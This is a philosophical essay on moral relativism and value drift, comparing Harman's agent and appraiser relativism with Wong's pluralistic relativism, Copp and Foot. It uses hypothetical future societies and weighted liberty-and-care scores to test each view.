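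The first assumption is closely related to Harman's idea of an inner judgement, which he introduced in his 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended" (published in Spanish as Harman (2015), *Una defensa del relativismo moral*). An inner judgement says that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. It implies that the agent has reasons to act as the speaker recommends. The speaker endorses those reasons and supposes that the audience does too.

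Harman imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth with no concern for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would injure one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack, though we would resist them and regard them as terrible enemies whom we must repel or even destroy. He thinks the same about a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who learned as a child to honor the "family" and despise everyone else. If we told him that he ought not to kill a bank manager, he would laugh.

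Harman's best-known example is Hitler. Harman thinks "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak. To test whether this is only because the crime was so enormous, he compares Stalin, who also murdered on a vast scale. A sympathizer might believe that Stalin was horrified at the prospect of killing millions but thought the alternative was even worse. Anyone who accepted this story could naturally say that it was still wrong of Stalin to go ahead. Harman concludes that the statement about Hitler sounds odd because we suppose the considerations behind our judgement could not have moved Hitler.

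We can still call Hitler evil, say that what he did was wrong, and say that it ought never to have happened. Harman distinguishes the "ought to do," which relates an agent to an action, from the "ought to be," which evaluates a state of affairs. Only the first requires the agent to have reasons. So Nora can say that it ought not to be the case that anyone lives as Descendants E do, even if she can't say that Descendants E ought not to live that way.

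The 1975 paper leaves open whether some moralities are objectively better than others. Stich's note *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?* reports a firmer position from a later seminar, that no moral framework is true and that one is better than another only relative to some framework. Stich adds that one framework might be better than another relative to both. Descendants E could be an example. If neglected workers fall ill and produce less, people who value only output have a reason, by their own standard, to start valuing care.

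Descendants E may not be a good example of normative moral relativism. Tilley (1995), in *Two Kinds of Moral Relativism*, points out that people who escape one set of moral demands don't necessarily fall under another. Suppose a demand counts as moral only if it concerns promoting human well-being, and it applies only to people whose desires could lead them to act on it. Anyone who lacks those desires is then subject to no moral demands, and there could be a single true morality that didn't extend to everyone. If output for its own sake is not a moral concern, Descendants E fail condition 3, and they resemble the beings from outer space more than they resemble people with a different morality. Descendants D, who care about the same two things as Nora, are a much better example.

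### Why commentators find both kinds of relativism in Harman

*A ‘Parallel Arguments’ Response to Harman’s Case for Appraiser Relativism* illustrates agent relativism with the contrast between Hitler and Stalin, in which two people perform similar acts and a difference in their psychology determines which of them does wrong. But the paper treats Harman as an appraiser relativist when he compares right and wrong to mass, which physicists measure relative to a frame of reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that his account of inner judgements combines the two views, because he assumes that the person judging and the person addressed have both joined the same implicit agreement. For Harman, a group has an agreement when each member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others also intend to, even if they never formally agreed.

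Harman's position therefore differs from pure agent relativism when the judge and the agent have little in common. A pure agent relativist in 2026 can say, without qualification, that Tomas acts rightly as long as he follows his own standard. Harman thinks it is a misuse of language to judge agents by a morality they don't accept, or to judge them by a morality the speaker doesn't accept without making this clear. Nora may say, "By their lights, Tomas ought to move in with his grandmother," just as someone who intends to hit back may say, "As a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek." Neither would be making an inner judgement. Harman expects relativists with very different moralities mostly to refrain from inner judgements about each other, so the clash between Nora's and Tomas's verdicts, which appraiser relativists try to explain, would seldom arise.

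Nora and Tomas do share some concerns, and Harman's analysis allows for this. He treats "ought" as a relation between an agent, an action, a set of considerations and a set of motivating attitudes. Suppose Descendants D could adopt a reform that would raise liberty by 2 points and lower care by 1. By Nora's weights, this is a gain of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. By the descendants' weights, it is a loss of 0.1, since 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1. Nora can truly say that, considering only liberty, they ought to adopt the reform, because liberty has some weight with them, but not that they ought to adopt it all things considered.

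### What follows for value drift

Descendants can still make mistakes. Suppose Descendants D are wrong about the reform, and it would in fact lower care by only half a point. The reform would be a gain of 0.25 by their own weights, so they ought to adopt it, even if nobody alive in 2300 thinks so. Descendants can also fail to see what their own principles imply, or see it and not act on it, as Descendants F do. But if they have the facts right, reason well and live by what they accept, agent relativists can't accuse them of doing wrong, however far their values have drifted from Nora's.

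Agent relativists also judge the people who cause the drift by the standards those people hold at the time. A government that censors its critics in 2150 to change people's values does wrong if its own standards forbid censorship. But the great-grandchildren of that generation, who grow up with the new values and endorse them on reflection, do no wrong by living accordingly.

Nora need not welcome any of this. Agent relativism exempts Descendants E from her standard, but she is still bound by it. If it requires her to protect future people's liberty, then she ought to try to prevent a world like that of Descendants E, even though nobody in it would be doing anything wrong. Her belief that such a world would be terrible isn't a judgement about what its inhabitants ought to do, so agent relativism doesn't apply to it unless a whole future has an agent whose standard could be used to judge it.

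### Whether "follow your own standard" is a universal demand

Critics often define relativism as the view that there are no universal moral principles and that people ought to follow the principles of their own group. The second claim is itself a universal moral principle, so the definition is inconsistent. Harman agrees, but thinks this only shows that relativists need a better definition.

A similar objection applies to his own. If Nora is subject to a demand and Tomas isn't, this can't be arbitrary. Some general principle must make people with a certain characteristic subject to the demand and exempt everyone else. That principle looks like the shared demand that condition 4 rules out. An existentialist who thinks that people are subject only to the principles they accept seems to rely on a universal demand not to be a hypocrite.

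Harman replies that the general principle needn't be a moral demand. The demand applies to Nora but not to Tomas because, given the different demands they already accepted, it is rational for her to accept it but not for him. If some demand on both of them explains this difference, it is the demand to be rational. Similarly, two detectives with different evidence ought to believe different things, and the norm that applies to both, roughly "follow the evidence", isn't a moral one.

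This seems a good reply, but it works only for relativists who think, as Harman does, that what people can rationally accept determines which demands apply to them. Someone who holds that everybody morally ought to obey the norms of their group is still proposing a universal moral demand. The two positions also differ on what Descendants F do wrong. On Harman's account, they do wrong because they accept a demand to look after one another and don't meet it. They aren't also guilty of hypocrisy unless they accept a demand not to be hypocrites.

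The philosopher William Frankena objected that relativism violates a rule of moral language, that anyone who judges an act right or good must judge any relevantly similar act the same way. Harman replies that people can change how they use a term when they find that it rests on a false assumption, as Einstein did with "simultaneous". A relativist can't accept that whatever would be wrong for him would be wrong for anyone in a similar situation. But Harman does accept the converse, that whatever is wrong for someone else would be wrong for him in a similar situation. So Nora can excuse Tomas from demands that she accepts, but she can't condemn him for anything she would permit herself.

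### Whether moral demands need motivating reasons

Harman's first assumption is a form of internalism, and many philosophers reject it. Externalists think that a moral demand can apply to people even if nothing could move them to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that internalism is not a standard part of arguments for relativism, and that some relativists, including Wong, criticize it.

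Harman defends the assumption by comparing morality with law. A legal demand applies to everyone in a territory who meets certain conditions, whether or not they have any reason to obey. By contrast, someone subject to a moral demand has a compelling reason to act on it. Harman thinks that someone has a compelling reason to do something only if sound reasoning would lead them to decide to do it, provided they were well-informed and clever enough. The beings from outer space have no concern from which such reasoning could start.

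Frankena suggested that an externalist could distinguish two senses of "reason". A motivating reason could lead a person to act, while a justifying reason is a reason to think that one ought to act. The beings from outer space could have a justifying reason to spare us without a motivating one. Harman answers that nobody has given evidence of this ambiguity and that the proposal is circular. To think that one ought to do something is to think that one has reasons to do it. If these are justifying reasons in Frankena's sense, then to think that one ought to do something is to think that one has reason to think that one ought to do it.

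The circularity is a problem for Frankena's definition, but an externalist could drop the definition and say that someone's pain counts against causing it, whether or not the agent cares. Harman's argument doesn't apply to this position. It also doesn't refute the Kantian view that reason alone can motivate. In the 1975 paper, he assumes that this view is wrong and postpones the discussion.

He therefore relies heavily on examples, which people react to differently. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes asking students about invulnerable Martians who don't care about human beings and have no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming them. Some students say that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Others say that it would, then change their minds when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. A third group says that they took him to mean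 no selfish reason, and that they don't see how the Martians could lack a moral one. Harman treats this last answer as strong evidence that a student is not a relativist. The example may be a good way to identify relativists, but it can't do much to persuade anyone else, because people who reject his conclusion also reject his description of the case.

Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, offers a different explanation of why it sounds odd to tell the killer that he ought not to kill Ortcutt. Telling a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian makes no sense, because nothing we say could be a reason for a car. But the killer would understand and probably agree if we said, "Your job is to kill Ortcutt, so you ought to get it over with." If that statement makes sense, its denial should too. Lomasky thinks that telling the killer he ought not to kill is pointless rather than senseless,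 because it won't influence him. The same judgment could have a point when addressed to someone else, such as an anxious Kantian who wonders whether the killer ought to keep his promise to do the job.

Lomasky's explanation fits descendants well. If Tomas lives centuries after Nora, nothing she says to him can influence him, which on this view explains why lecturing him seems odd. But she could usefully tell her contemporaries that it would be wrong of their descendants to live in a certain way, since her contemporaries are deciding how to bring up their children. Harman could concede that such statements make sense and still say they are false, because the demand doesn't apply. Lomasky's argument weakens the evidence from language for Harman's first assumption, but doesn't show that the assumption is false.

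### Atrocities that their perpetrators endorse

Suppose Descendants E kill everyone who becomes too old to work, because this increases output. They have no false beliefs about this, they have thought it over, and they all expect to die in the same way. If the norms of the agent's group settle what is right, as in Lyons's definition, then "it was morally right of them to kill the old" is true, even if Nora says it. Tilley (2000), in *Cultural Relativism*, considers agent relativism of this kind very implausible.

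Harman isn't committed to this conclusion. His first assumption gives only a necessary condition for a demand to apply to someone. It implies that the demand not to kill the old doesn't apply to Descendants E, but not that killing the old is right. And only someone who shared the killers' reasons could make the inner judgement that it was right of them to kill. So a relativist who combines agent and appraiser relativism at least doesn't have to praise the killers.

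Harman must still deny that it was wrong of them, which is already a problem. By his own account, it can be wrong of someone with a conscience to commit a massacre but not of someone who has none, so lacking a conscience seems to be an advantage. Harman would reply that we exclude Hitler from inner judgements because we think something worse of him. According to the "parallel arguments" paper, arguments of this kind seem to show at most that people can't rightly be blamed for doing what they had no psychological reason to avoid. That would be an objective truth about blame, so it would undermine appraiser relativism. It is also more lenient toward Hitler than most people would want to be.

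A common objection to relativism is that it can't account for the obvious, objective wrongness of the Holocaust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that relativists can reply that this begs the question. But the objector may mean that we have more reason to trust our conviction about the Holocaust than to trust any argument for relativism. This version is a strong objection to Harman, because his argument depends on a disputed claim about reasons. Many people will be more certain that it is wrong of Descendants E to kill the old than that moral demands apply only to those who could accept them.

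The objection applies to fewer cases than it may seem to, since people who commit atrocities often have false beliefs about their victims. Even by Harman's test, the demand not to kill applied to a Nazi who would have refused to take part if he had not believed Nazi racial theory, because only ignorance kept him from accepting that demand. The objection still applies to those who would have carried on even if they had known the truth.

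### Dissidents and people in several groups

Since people belong to several groups with conflicting norms, agent relativists have to say which group's norms count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this choice is a morally significant question, and that there is no objective way to divide humanity into the right groups. It also raises the question of whether dissidents who challenge their society's fundamental standards are necessarily wrong.

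Suppose Ines grows up among Descendants D but gives liberty a weight of 0.7. Her community expects her to stay at home and nurse her uncle, and she leaves. If the norms of her group determine what she ought to do, she does wrong, and so does every other reformer who breaks a norm the group really holds. On Harman's account, what matters is whether she shares the intentions that make up the agreement, and being born among people who do is not enough. If she has thought it through and does not share them, Descendants D can resent her or treat her as an outsider, but they can't truly say that it was wrong of her to leave.

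This answer is more favorable to dissidents, but also to the Murder, Incorporated employee, who has opted out of our agreement in the same way. The more a standard depends on what each individual accepts, the less it can require of anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the related point that moving from groups to individuals gives up the idea of shared moral truth, which many relativists see as one of relativism's main attractions.

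If Ines accepts both her family's morality and her own, she is in Antigone's position, and Harman allows that conflicting judgements about her can both be true. He doesn't think this makes the view incoherent, but it means she may be unable to work out what she ought to do from her own standards.

### Predecessors who manufacture acceptance

If agent relativism is true, people alive now can influence what will be right for their descendants by influencing what their descendants will accept. Suppose that in 2026 a rich family, acting in its own interest, founds schools that teach its tenants' children to regard serving the family as the purpose of life. The schools succeed, and by 2300 the tenants sincerely accept a demand to serve. The family's heirs also accept the arrangement. Agent relativism then implies that the heirs do no wrong by keeping it up, while a tenant who shirks does wrong.

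Harman discusses a similar problem. Critics say that agreements made under pressure aren't binding, and that there must therefore be moral principles more basic than any agreement. Harman replies that the principle that forced agreements don't bind is itself part of our agreement, which can therefore condemn some of its own contents. He imagines a society in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery. In one version, the society's other principles and the facts together imply that nobody should own slaves, but a myth that slaves are subhuman hides the contradiction. The owners then ought to free their slaves even by their own society's standard. In the other version, nothing in the society's morality counts against slavery. Harman accepts that the owners are then not morally required to free anyone, although we may still call the society unjust.

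Which version the tenants resemble depends on what the schools taught them. If the schools taught that crops fail unless the family owns the land, the tenants' acceptance rests on a falsehood. Taken literally, Harman's first assumption doesn't help them, because its exception is for people who fail to accept a demand through ignorance, and the tenants accept this one through ignorance. But he also summarizes the assumption as saying that a demand applies to someone only if it is rational for that person to accept it. A deceived tenant could escape the demand on those grounds.

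Tenants whom nobody deceived are harder to help. The schools might simply have praised service and discouraged ambition from infancy. The tenants would then reason from their existing intentions and desires, as Harman says everyone does, and might find nothing to revise. He doubts that a society could have a morality with nothing against slavery, because treating people differently according to their birth is arbitrary, and the wish for coherence works against arbitrary distinctions. But he admits that inertia and the owners' interests may be stronger than that wish. Slaves can strengthen the case for change by threatening to rebel, but contented tenants would make no such threat.

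Harman and Lomasky later debated how people would react to learning where their morality came from. Harman had suggested that we think it worse to harm people than to fail to help them because our morality is an implicit bargain. Rich and poor both benefit from a rule against harm, but a strong duty to help would fall mostly on the rich. Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, replies that anyone who learned this would be inclined to revise their commitment to both duties, since they would see that the poor had merely failed to get a better deal. Harman objected that this reply assumes relativism is false. Lomasky agrees, but thinks it circular to dismiss people's intuitions for that reason while claiming that relativism explains them best.

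Relativists can use Lomasky's observation without accepting his conclusion. The origin of the tenants' values is a nonmoral fact. If the tenants would reject the demand to serve once they learned that the founders had designed it for profit, then it isn't rational for them to accept the demand, and it doesn't apply to them. Many manufactured values would fail this test. But a thorough founder would also teach the tenants not to care where their values came from, and their values would then pass. The relativist can't easily discount such an upbringing, because every upbringing gives children values they didn't choose. Separating education from manipulation requires a standard. The schools are acceptable by the tenants' own standard, and agent relativists don't apply Nora's standard to tenants.

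Agent relativists can still judge the founders by the founders' own standard. If the founders accepted that one ought not to manipulate children, they did wrong, though this doesn't release the tenants. If they accepted no such demand, and this wasn't due to ignorance or bad reasoning, nobody in the story does anything wrong. Descendants' standards also can't guide the people who are deciding what those standards will be. If one kind of school would produce Descendants D and another Descendants E, each group would live rightly by its own standard, and the people choosing between the schools would have only their own standard to go by.

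## Wong's pluralistic relativism: limits on which moralities are acceptable

Agent relativists have no standard for faulting schools that raise contented tenants, and appraiser relativists have only Nora's standard. Wong thinks facts about human beings supply another. He defends pluralistic relativism, the view that several moralities are true but human nature and the purpose of morality limit which ones can be. He set it out at length in *Natural Moralities* (2006) and returned to it in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023). Christopher Gowans, who writes the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral relativism, reviewed the first book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He thought it was arguably the most systematic and persuasive defense of relativism yet, though he is also one of Wong's more thorough critics.

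### Moral ambivalence

Wong starts from an experience he calls moral ambivalence, in which someone disagrees with another person about a serious moral question, recognizes that the other person is reasonable, and becomes less sure that her own view is uniquely right. Wong thinks this usually happens when the two people hold the same values but rank them differently, because these shared values let each see the sense in the other's position.

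One of Wong's examples comes from the film *A Great Wall* (1986), in which a Chinese American family visits relatives in China. The daughter of the Chinese family learns about privacy from her American cousin and objects when her mother opens and reads her mail. The mother is baffled that she should need permission to find out what is going on in her daughter's life. A viewer may well feel that both have a point.

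Wong sees this as one case of the conflict he grew up with, which recurs around the world. Relationship-centred moralities give priority to the duties that come with family and community. They include Confucian ethics, the Ubuntu ethics of southern Africa, which holds that a person becomes fully a person through relationships with others, and the ethics of many Native American peoples, some of whom treat animals, plants and land as something like kin. Autonomy-centred moralities give priority to rights that protect people's freedom to live as they please. The two sets of values also support each other. Wong observes that in the United States, a lack of mutual care and respect made people willing to deny disfavored groups the vote, so anyone who cares about rights has a reason to care about relationships.

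Wong accepts that factual mistakes explain many moral disagreements, and he adds that people tend to believe whatever justifies practices that benefit them. A successful man may believe he owes his success to nobody, because he remembers his struggles better than the help he had. But Wong denies that such errors explain every important disagreement, and he thinks few people have looked closely enough at other traditions to say that they do. Philosophers of disagreement often discuss two friends who split a restaurant tip in their heads and get different answers. On one well-known view, each friend then has as much reason to doubt her answer as to keep it. Wong thinks moral disputes are harder because we often can't tell whether the other side has the same evidence, and he recommends studying the other tradition seriously before deciding.

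Wong concedes that such study could end up supporting universalism. After studying Confucian ethics, he concluded that its best versions are not in error, and that the same is true of the best versions of some Western ethics. But in an interview with Marshall in *The Pluralist*, he said he was not at all sure that he had got to the bottom of things. His case depends heavily on his own assessment of a few traditions.

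Gowans doubts that ambivalence is common. Many people will grant that their opponents are reasonable, but few take this as a challenge to the correctness of their own position. Wong might reply that they should feel more ambivalent. Gowans thinks an argument for that would probably repeat the argument for pluralistic relativism, so ambivalence would follow from accepting the theory and would no longer be evidence for it. He adds that Wong can do without this evidence. Wong's more important claim is that the facts about human nature rule out some moralities but leave several acceptable.

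### What morality is for

Wong approaches morality as a naturalist, drawing on psychology, anthropology and evolutionary biology and recognizing no sharp line between these sciences and the theory of knowledge. Wong sees morality as a part of human culture that promotes and regulates cooperation without relying on force and helps each person to order conflicting motives. People have physical needs, social needs and a need for knowledge. Their motives range from selfish to altruistic, and Wong attributes both kinds to natural selection.

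Wong compares moralities to bridges. Bridges exist only because people want to cross rivers, so in that sense they are human inventions. But an engineer can't design one however they like, because the materials and the purpose determine whether it stands. So although many designs will carry traffic, many others will fall down.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A true morality must perform both functions for beings with human motives.
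2. Given those motives, a morality can do this only if it has certain features.
3. More than one morality has all of these features.
4. No further fact makes one of these moralities the correct one.
5. So several moralities are true, and others are not.

A universalist can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. A sceptic may ask why performing a function should make a morality true.

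Wong's statement of the second function has changed. In *Natural Moralities*, according to Gowans, it was to sustain individual flourishing. In the interview, which falls between the two books, it was to create some order among a person's motives, and the summary of the 2023 book calls it "internal motivational coherence". The difference matters for Descendants E because someone trained from infancy to want nothing except production might have coherent motives without flourishing in any sense that most people would recognize.

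### The five limits

Wong discusses five main limits, though he does not always list them together. In the interview he names reciprocity, justifiability to the governed, and accommodation. Gowans's account of *Natural Moralities* leaves out justifiability but adds effective agency and personal ties.

Reciprocity is a norm of returning good for good. Cooperation often requires sacrifices, and because most people are partly self-interested, they are more willing to make them when they can expect something in return. Requiring this norm rules out any morality under which some people are expected to contribute all their lives and get nothing back. Wong does not specify how large the return must be. Gowans describes it as fitting or roughly proportional, and societies can disagree about what is fitting.

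Effective agency is the ability to set fairly clear priorities among one's ends, and to plan and act with a reasonable chance of achieving them. It depends on an effective identity, which includes self-esteem, the ability to balance the different sides of one's life, and the capacity to work out what social norms imply. Wong thinks that people need these abilities if morality is to serve its functions, including helping them to flourish. The limit therefore counts against moralities that keep a class of people too intimidated or confused to form their own aims. It does not seem to require independence from custom, since a dutiful son who understands his obligations and is able to meet them can be an effective agent.

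The third limit, room for personal ties, follows from how people acquire these abilities. Other people shape our characters, above all those who look after us when we are small. So an adequate morality must foster family-like relationships and allow special duties to particular people to restrict the demands of impartial concern. This rules out a morality on which parents owe their own children no more than they owe every other child. The limit rests on evidence about how children develop, so better evidence could change it. If the people of 2300 found another reliable way to raise capable and confident adults, the case for family ties in particular would weaken.

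Justifiability to the governed requires that people's reasons for subordinating others not rely on falsehoods, such as the natural inferiority of a race or the natural incapacity of women. Wong derives this limit from the historical claim that morality evolved as a distinctive way of securing largely voluntary cooperation, so people must be able to accept it without coercion or deception. The limit rules out the defense of slavery offered in 1859 by a lawyer named O'Connor, who claimed that nature had denied Black people both the intellect to govern and the willingness to work. It also rules out the tenants' schools if they taught falsehoods about the land, a case that Harman's theory could cover only if stretched somewhat.

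Accommodation is a willingness to stay on constructive terms with people despite serious and perhaps permanent disagreements. People who share values still interpret and rank them differently, and cooperation would come under impossible pressure if it always required agreement. Gowans reports that Wong asks people not only to coexist peacefully but also, where possible, to learn from the other side, compromise, and settle disputes in ways that preserve relationships. A morality that treated disagreement as sufficient grounds for persecution would not meet the requirement of accommodation.

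Relativism doesn't by itself support tolerance. As Gowans explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong derives accommodation mainly from the needs of cooperation, which every morality has to serve. His 1984 argument for tolerance instead used a separate principle about justifying interference to the people affected.

### Two verdicts on descendants

In *Natural Moralities*, the norms a group accepts determine when its members' moral statements are true, provided that the norms respect the universal limits. This is a form of appraiser relativism that restricts which appraisers' standards count. Nora can therefore ask whether her descendants' morality is adequate, and how their way of life compares with hers by her own standard.

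Suppose, for illustration, that a morality divides a total weight of 1 between liberty and care, and is adequate if and only if it gives each at least 0.2. (Wong uses no numbers, and the two minimums are a crude substitute for his five limits.) Any morality that gives liberty a weight from 0.2 to 0.8 is then adequate.

| Group | Is its morality adequate? | Nora's comparison with the present community | Would every adequate standard agree with her? |
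|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants D | yes | worse, 5.2 against 6.8 | no, D do better if liberty weighs less than 0.5 |
| Descendants E | no | worse, 1 against 6.8 | yes, the present community never scores below 4.8 |
| Descendants F | yes | worse, 5.5 against 6.8 | yes, the present community always leads by at least 1.2 |

On Wong's view, Nora can say that the way of life of Descendants D is worse than hers and also that their morality is one of the true ones. Tomas can say the same about her. Descendants F have an adequate morality but don't live by it, so the complaint against them is about their conduct. The limits matter most for Descendants E. They score 9 by their own standard, and an unrestricted relativist counts this verdict as good as Nora's. Wong can exclude it, and then nobody with an adequate morality thinks that Descendants E live well.

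Wong can also say more than Harman about killing people who become too old to work. Killing them after a lifetime of labor is hard to reconcile with any norm of reciprocity. If it violates reciprocity, the norm that permits the killing lies outside Wong's limits, and Descendants E speak falsely when they call the killing right, even if nothing in their psychology could move them to stop. According to Gowans, Wong thinks that human beings in general must be capable of responding to moral reasons, since otherwise morality could not serve its function, but that no particular individual need be rationally required to respond.

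Wong's limits also distinguish changes from one adequate morality to another from changes that lead to an inadequate one. If the weight on liberty drifts from 0.7 to 0.3, Nora may regret it, but she can't claim that her descendants have made a moral mistake. If the population drifts toward valuing only output, people with any adequate morality could call it a loss.

Nora's own morality must pass the same test. Wong thinks liberal moralities depend on community to produce the capable agents they value, and he told Marshall that Americans have begun to suffer from treating nearly every moral issue as a matter of individual rights. A descendant who gave care more weight might be correcting a fault that even Nora should recognize.

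### Copp and Foot

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Copp argued in 1995 that something is morally wrong only in relation to some society's justified moral code, and that a code is justified only if rationality requires that society to select it. The choice depends partly on the society's nonmoral values, which vary, but much more on its basic needs, which Copp thinks are the same everywhere. Every society needs to maintain its population and its system of cooperation from one generation to the next. A justified code must also promote what individuals need to be minimally rational agents, including physical survival, self-respect and friendship.

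Copp therefore expects justified codes to resemble one another closely, whereas Wong allows more variety. Copp's conclusion requires that societies share the same needs and that those needs far outweigh their other values in deciding which code is rational to choose. The second claim is harder to defend, because Descendants E might understand that people need friendship and still rank output above it.

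If Copp is right, though, he can answer Descendants E without referring to Nora. Their justified code is the one they would be rational to select, given their needs, and it differs from the code they live by. So they act wrongly by a standard that is in some sense their own. Agent relativists could welcome this result, except that Descendants E have never accepted that standard.

Philippa Foot arrived at a similar position, more tentatively, from the objectivist side. She argued that the concept of a moral code restricts what can count as one, and that human nature restricts what a good life can be. Some moral truths are therefore objective, for example that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong. But she thought these considerations might leave some disagreements unresolved, and that in such cases a judgement might be true by one society's standards and false by another's, much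 as with standards of beauty.

On Foot's view, Descendants E may not have a moral code at all. Descendants D are perhaps a more telling comparison, since she and Wong can agree there that neither set of weights is simply correct. Objectivists think that Foot gives up too soon, because a better understanding of human nature might still settle the dispute. Neither her argument nor Wong's rules this out, so both rely on an assumption about how inquiry will turn out.

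### Whether the limits are objectivism under another name

A universalist can try to adopt Wong's theory unchanged. A single true morality may contain general principles that require different conduct in different circumstances, or that permit either of two practices. The five limits would then be part of that morality, and it would permit choosing either 0.7 or 0.3, just as it permits choosing either of two honest professions.

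Wong's main reply is that moral truth depends on a group's norms as well as on the universal limits. Each morality also has local criteria, which express the priorities that distinguish it from others. A group has to settle many of these priorities together, because cooperation would break down if each person chose alone.

The dispute is over whether Nora's statement that Descendants D live worse is true. If both sets of weights are merely permissible, the universalist should say that it is not true, or that it only expresses a preference. Wong says that it is true when Nora makes it, and that Tomas also speaks truly when he denies it. A universalist can accept a great deal of variety, but not that two contradictory moral claims can both be correct, which is how Wong (2018) explains relativism in *Relativism and pluralism in moral epistemology*. Wong's view better fits the conviction with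 which Nora and Tomas speak, though universalists don't have to trust that conviction.

The reply is less convincing when a group is divided. Gowans imagines a few Confucian families in the United States who think their individualistic society has its priorities wrong. If the dominant group's norms determine what is true, the families are mistaken merely because most of their neighbors disagree. A fair procedure, such as open discussion followed by a majority vote, would not solve the problem, since people don't hold their values because a procedure produced them. Gowans expects Wong to answer that the families also belong to the Confucian tradition, whose norms support them. But this brings back the problem of people who belong to several groups, and Gowans finds no account in the book of which moral statements are true for them. If the answer depends on each person's mixture of memberships,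 the theory comes close to subjectivism.

In the interview, Wong denies that membership of a group is enough to subject anyone to its norms. Other people teach us our moral concepts, but each of us absorbs several influences and makes sense of them in her own way. This view better fits the Confucian families and Ines, who left Descendants D to live by her own priorities. It also weakens the reply to the universalist, which relied on groups to settle priorities. Wong seems to rely on accommodation to fill this gap, since he says people need it precisely because they differ so much within a single society. His 2023 book has a section on whether individuals or groups construct morality.

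Other critics think that Wong's view isn't relativist enough to require calling moralities true. Noncognitivists, who deny that moral judgements state facts, could agree that some moralities serve human beings badly and still see no reason to call the remaining ones true. Gowans remarks that Wong says little in response. Isaiah Berlin held that objective values such as liberty and equality conflict and have no common measure. He called this view pluralism and rejected the label "relativism". He could agree with Wong almost entirely about Descendants D, which suggests that the dispute is partly about terminology.

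### Whether the limits are too loose

The tenants whom nobody deceived are a good test of Wong's limits. Suppose the rich family repays their service with houses, medicine and protection, and the tenants have loving families, plan their lives competently within their station, and treat the occasional rebel kindly. This arrangement doesn't seem to break any of the limits. Wong could object that the tenants don't freely accept beliefs that the founders instilled for profit, but he would then have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary upbringing, which agent relativists also struggle to do. Gowans similarly says that a group's values surely can't become true under coercion or oppression, and that Wong needs to say more about which conditions are acceptable.

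A shrewder version of Descendants E would pose a similar problem for Wong. These descendants might reward workers and cuddle infants because both raise output. Wong requires a morality to contain certain norms, but it isn't clear that he could object to people who accept those norms for a bad reason.

In practice the limits probably exclude more than these examples suggest. Hierarchies have usually needed myths, and people readily believe whatever justifies their advantages, so a ban on false justifications rules out many historical moralities. O'Connor's defense of slavery, for example, depended on his claims about nature. A society might instead defend slavery without any myth, like the one Harman imagined in which no shared principle counts against it. The ban on falsehoods would not exclude this defense, but the reciprocity requirement would, unless the slaveholders could show that food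 and shelter were a fitting return for a life of forced labor.

Loose limits are also less of a problem for Wong than for an objectivist. Martha Nussbaum, who follows Aristotle, identifies virtues for areas of life that everyone shares, such as fear and bodily appetite. Human responses to appetite range from asceticism to hedonism, so Gowans argues that Nussbaum has to show that human nature narrows this range considerably. Wong doesn't have to show this. If several responses are adequate, Nora can still condemn some of them by her own priorities, as she can the tenants' arrangement. But she can't say that the tenants would be mistaken to disagree with her. Anyone who thinks they would be mistaken will find Wong's limits too loose, however he adjusts them.

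### Whether the limits import liberal values

Wong's criteria of capable agents, honest justifications and peaceful disagreement closely resemble liberal values. A critic might suspect that he is presenting the values of American universities as requirements of human nature.

The third limit is the best evidence against this. It counts against liberals who treat impartial principles as the whole of morality, and Wong uses it to criticize the liberal philosopher John Rawls for failing to account for the importance of family and community. He also accuses the philosopher Thomas Nagel of mistaking the acquisitiveness of American culture for a fixed part of human nature.

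Accommodation also has roots outside liberalism. Confucius taught that harmony is not the same as agreement, and the early Confucians Mencius and Xunzi thought that ministers should speak frankly to their rulers. But neither of them said that these ministers should be protected from an angry ruler. Wong borrows that protection from the language of rights. He thinks that Confucians today should add a right to free expression, because a society benefits when people can safely criticize the powerful.

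The requirement that a morality be justifiable to the governed is the limit most open to the charge, since it depends on the claim that morality developed as a largely voluntary form of cooperation. Wong's own history of the Chinese concept of rights complicates this claim. Chinese officials took up the Western term in the nineteenth century while trying to stop the opium trade, which Britain then forced on China by war. Power helped spread a moral idea that many people later valued for better reasons. Wong could say that people accept a norm as morality only to the extent that they accept it without force or deceit. But this looks more like a definition than a finding about how people accept norms, and the rulers of a deferential society could reject it.

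Gowans raises a version of the complaint that doesn't depend on liberalism. Mahayana Buddhists hold that everyone can become a Bodhisattva, someone who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings. They believe that meditation reveals how deeply interconnected people are, and that training in generosity, patience and other disciplines can overcome self-interest completely. If they are right, reciprocity is a concession to people who haven't finished their training. Wong allows that there may be legitimate ways of understanding human nature besides the naturalist's, but Gowans finds it unclear what this implies for his limits on acceptable moralities.

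A naturalist might answer that a morality has to organize whole populations, most of whom will never complete such a discipline. Gowans himself notes that some Buddhist moralities include forms of reciprocity. The naturalist's answer defends the limit for people as they are now. If training or medicine had freed most people from self-interest by 2300, Wong's argument would not require them to return good for good. It is even more doubtful that his limits would apply to minds that were never human.

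## Judging an act, a value system or a whole future

Wong's limits exclude the morality of Descendants E, but they don't settle whether Descendants D live better than Descendants F. Appraiser relativists and agent relativists seem to give opposite answers to that question.

### The scores side by side

The last column below is an inference from Wong's theory and uses the same invented minimum weight of 0.2 for liberty and for care as before.

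| Group | By the present weights | By the weights of D and F | By its own standard | Wong's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present community | 6.8 | 5.2 | 6.8 | adequate morality |
| Descendants D | 5.2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | adequate morality |
| Descendants E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9 | inadequate morality |
| Descendants F | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | adequate morality, badly followed |

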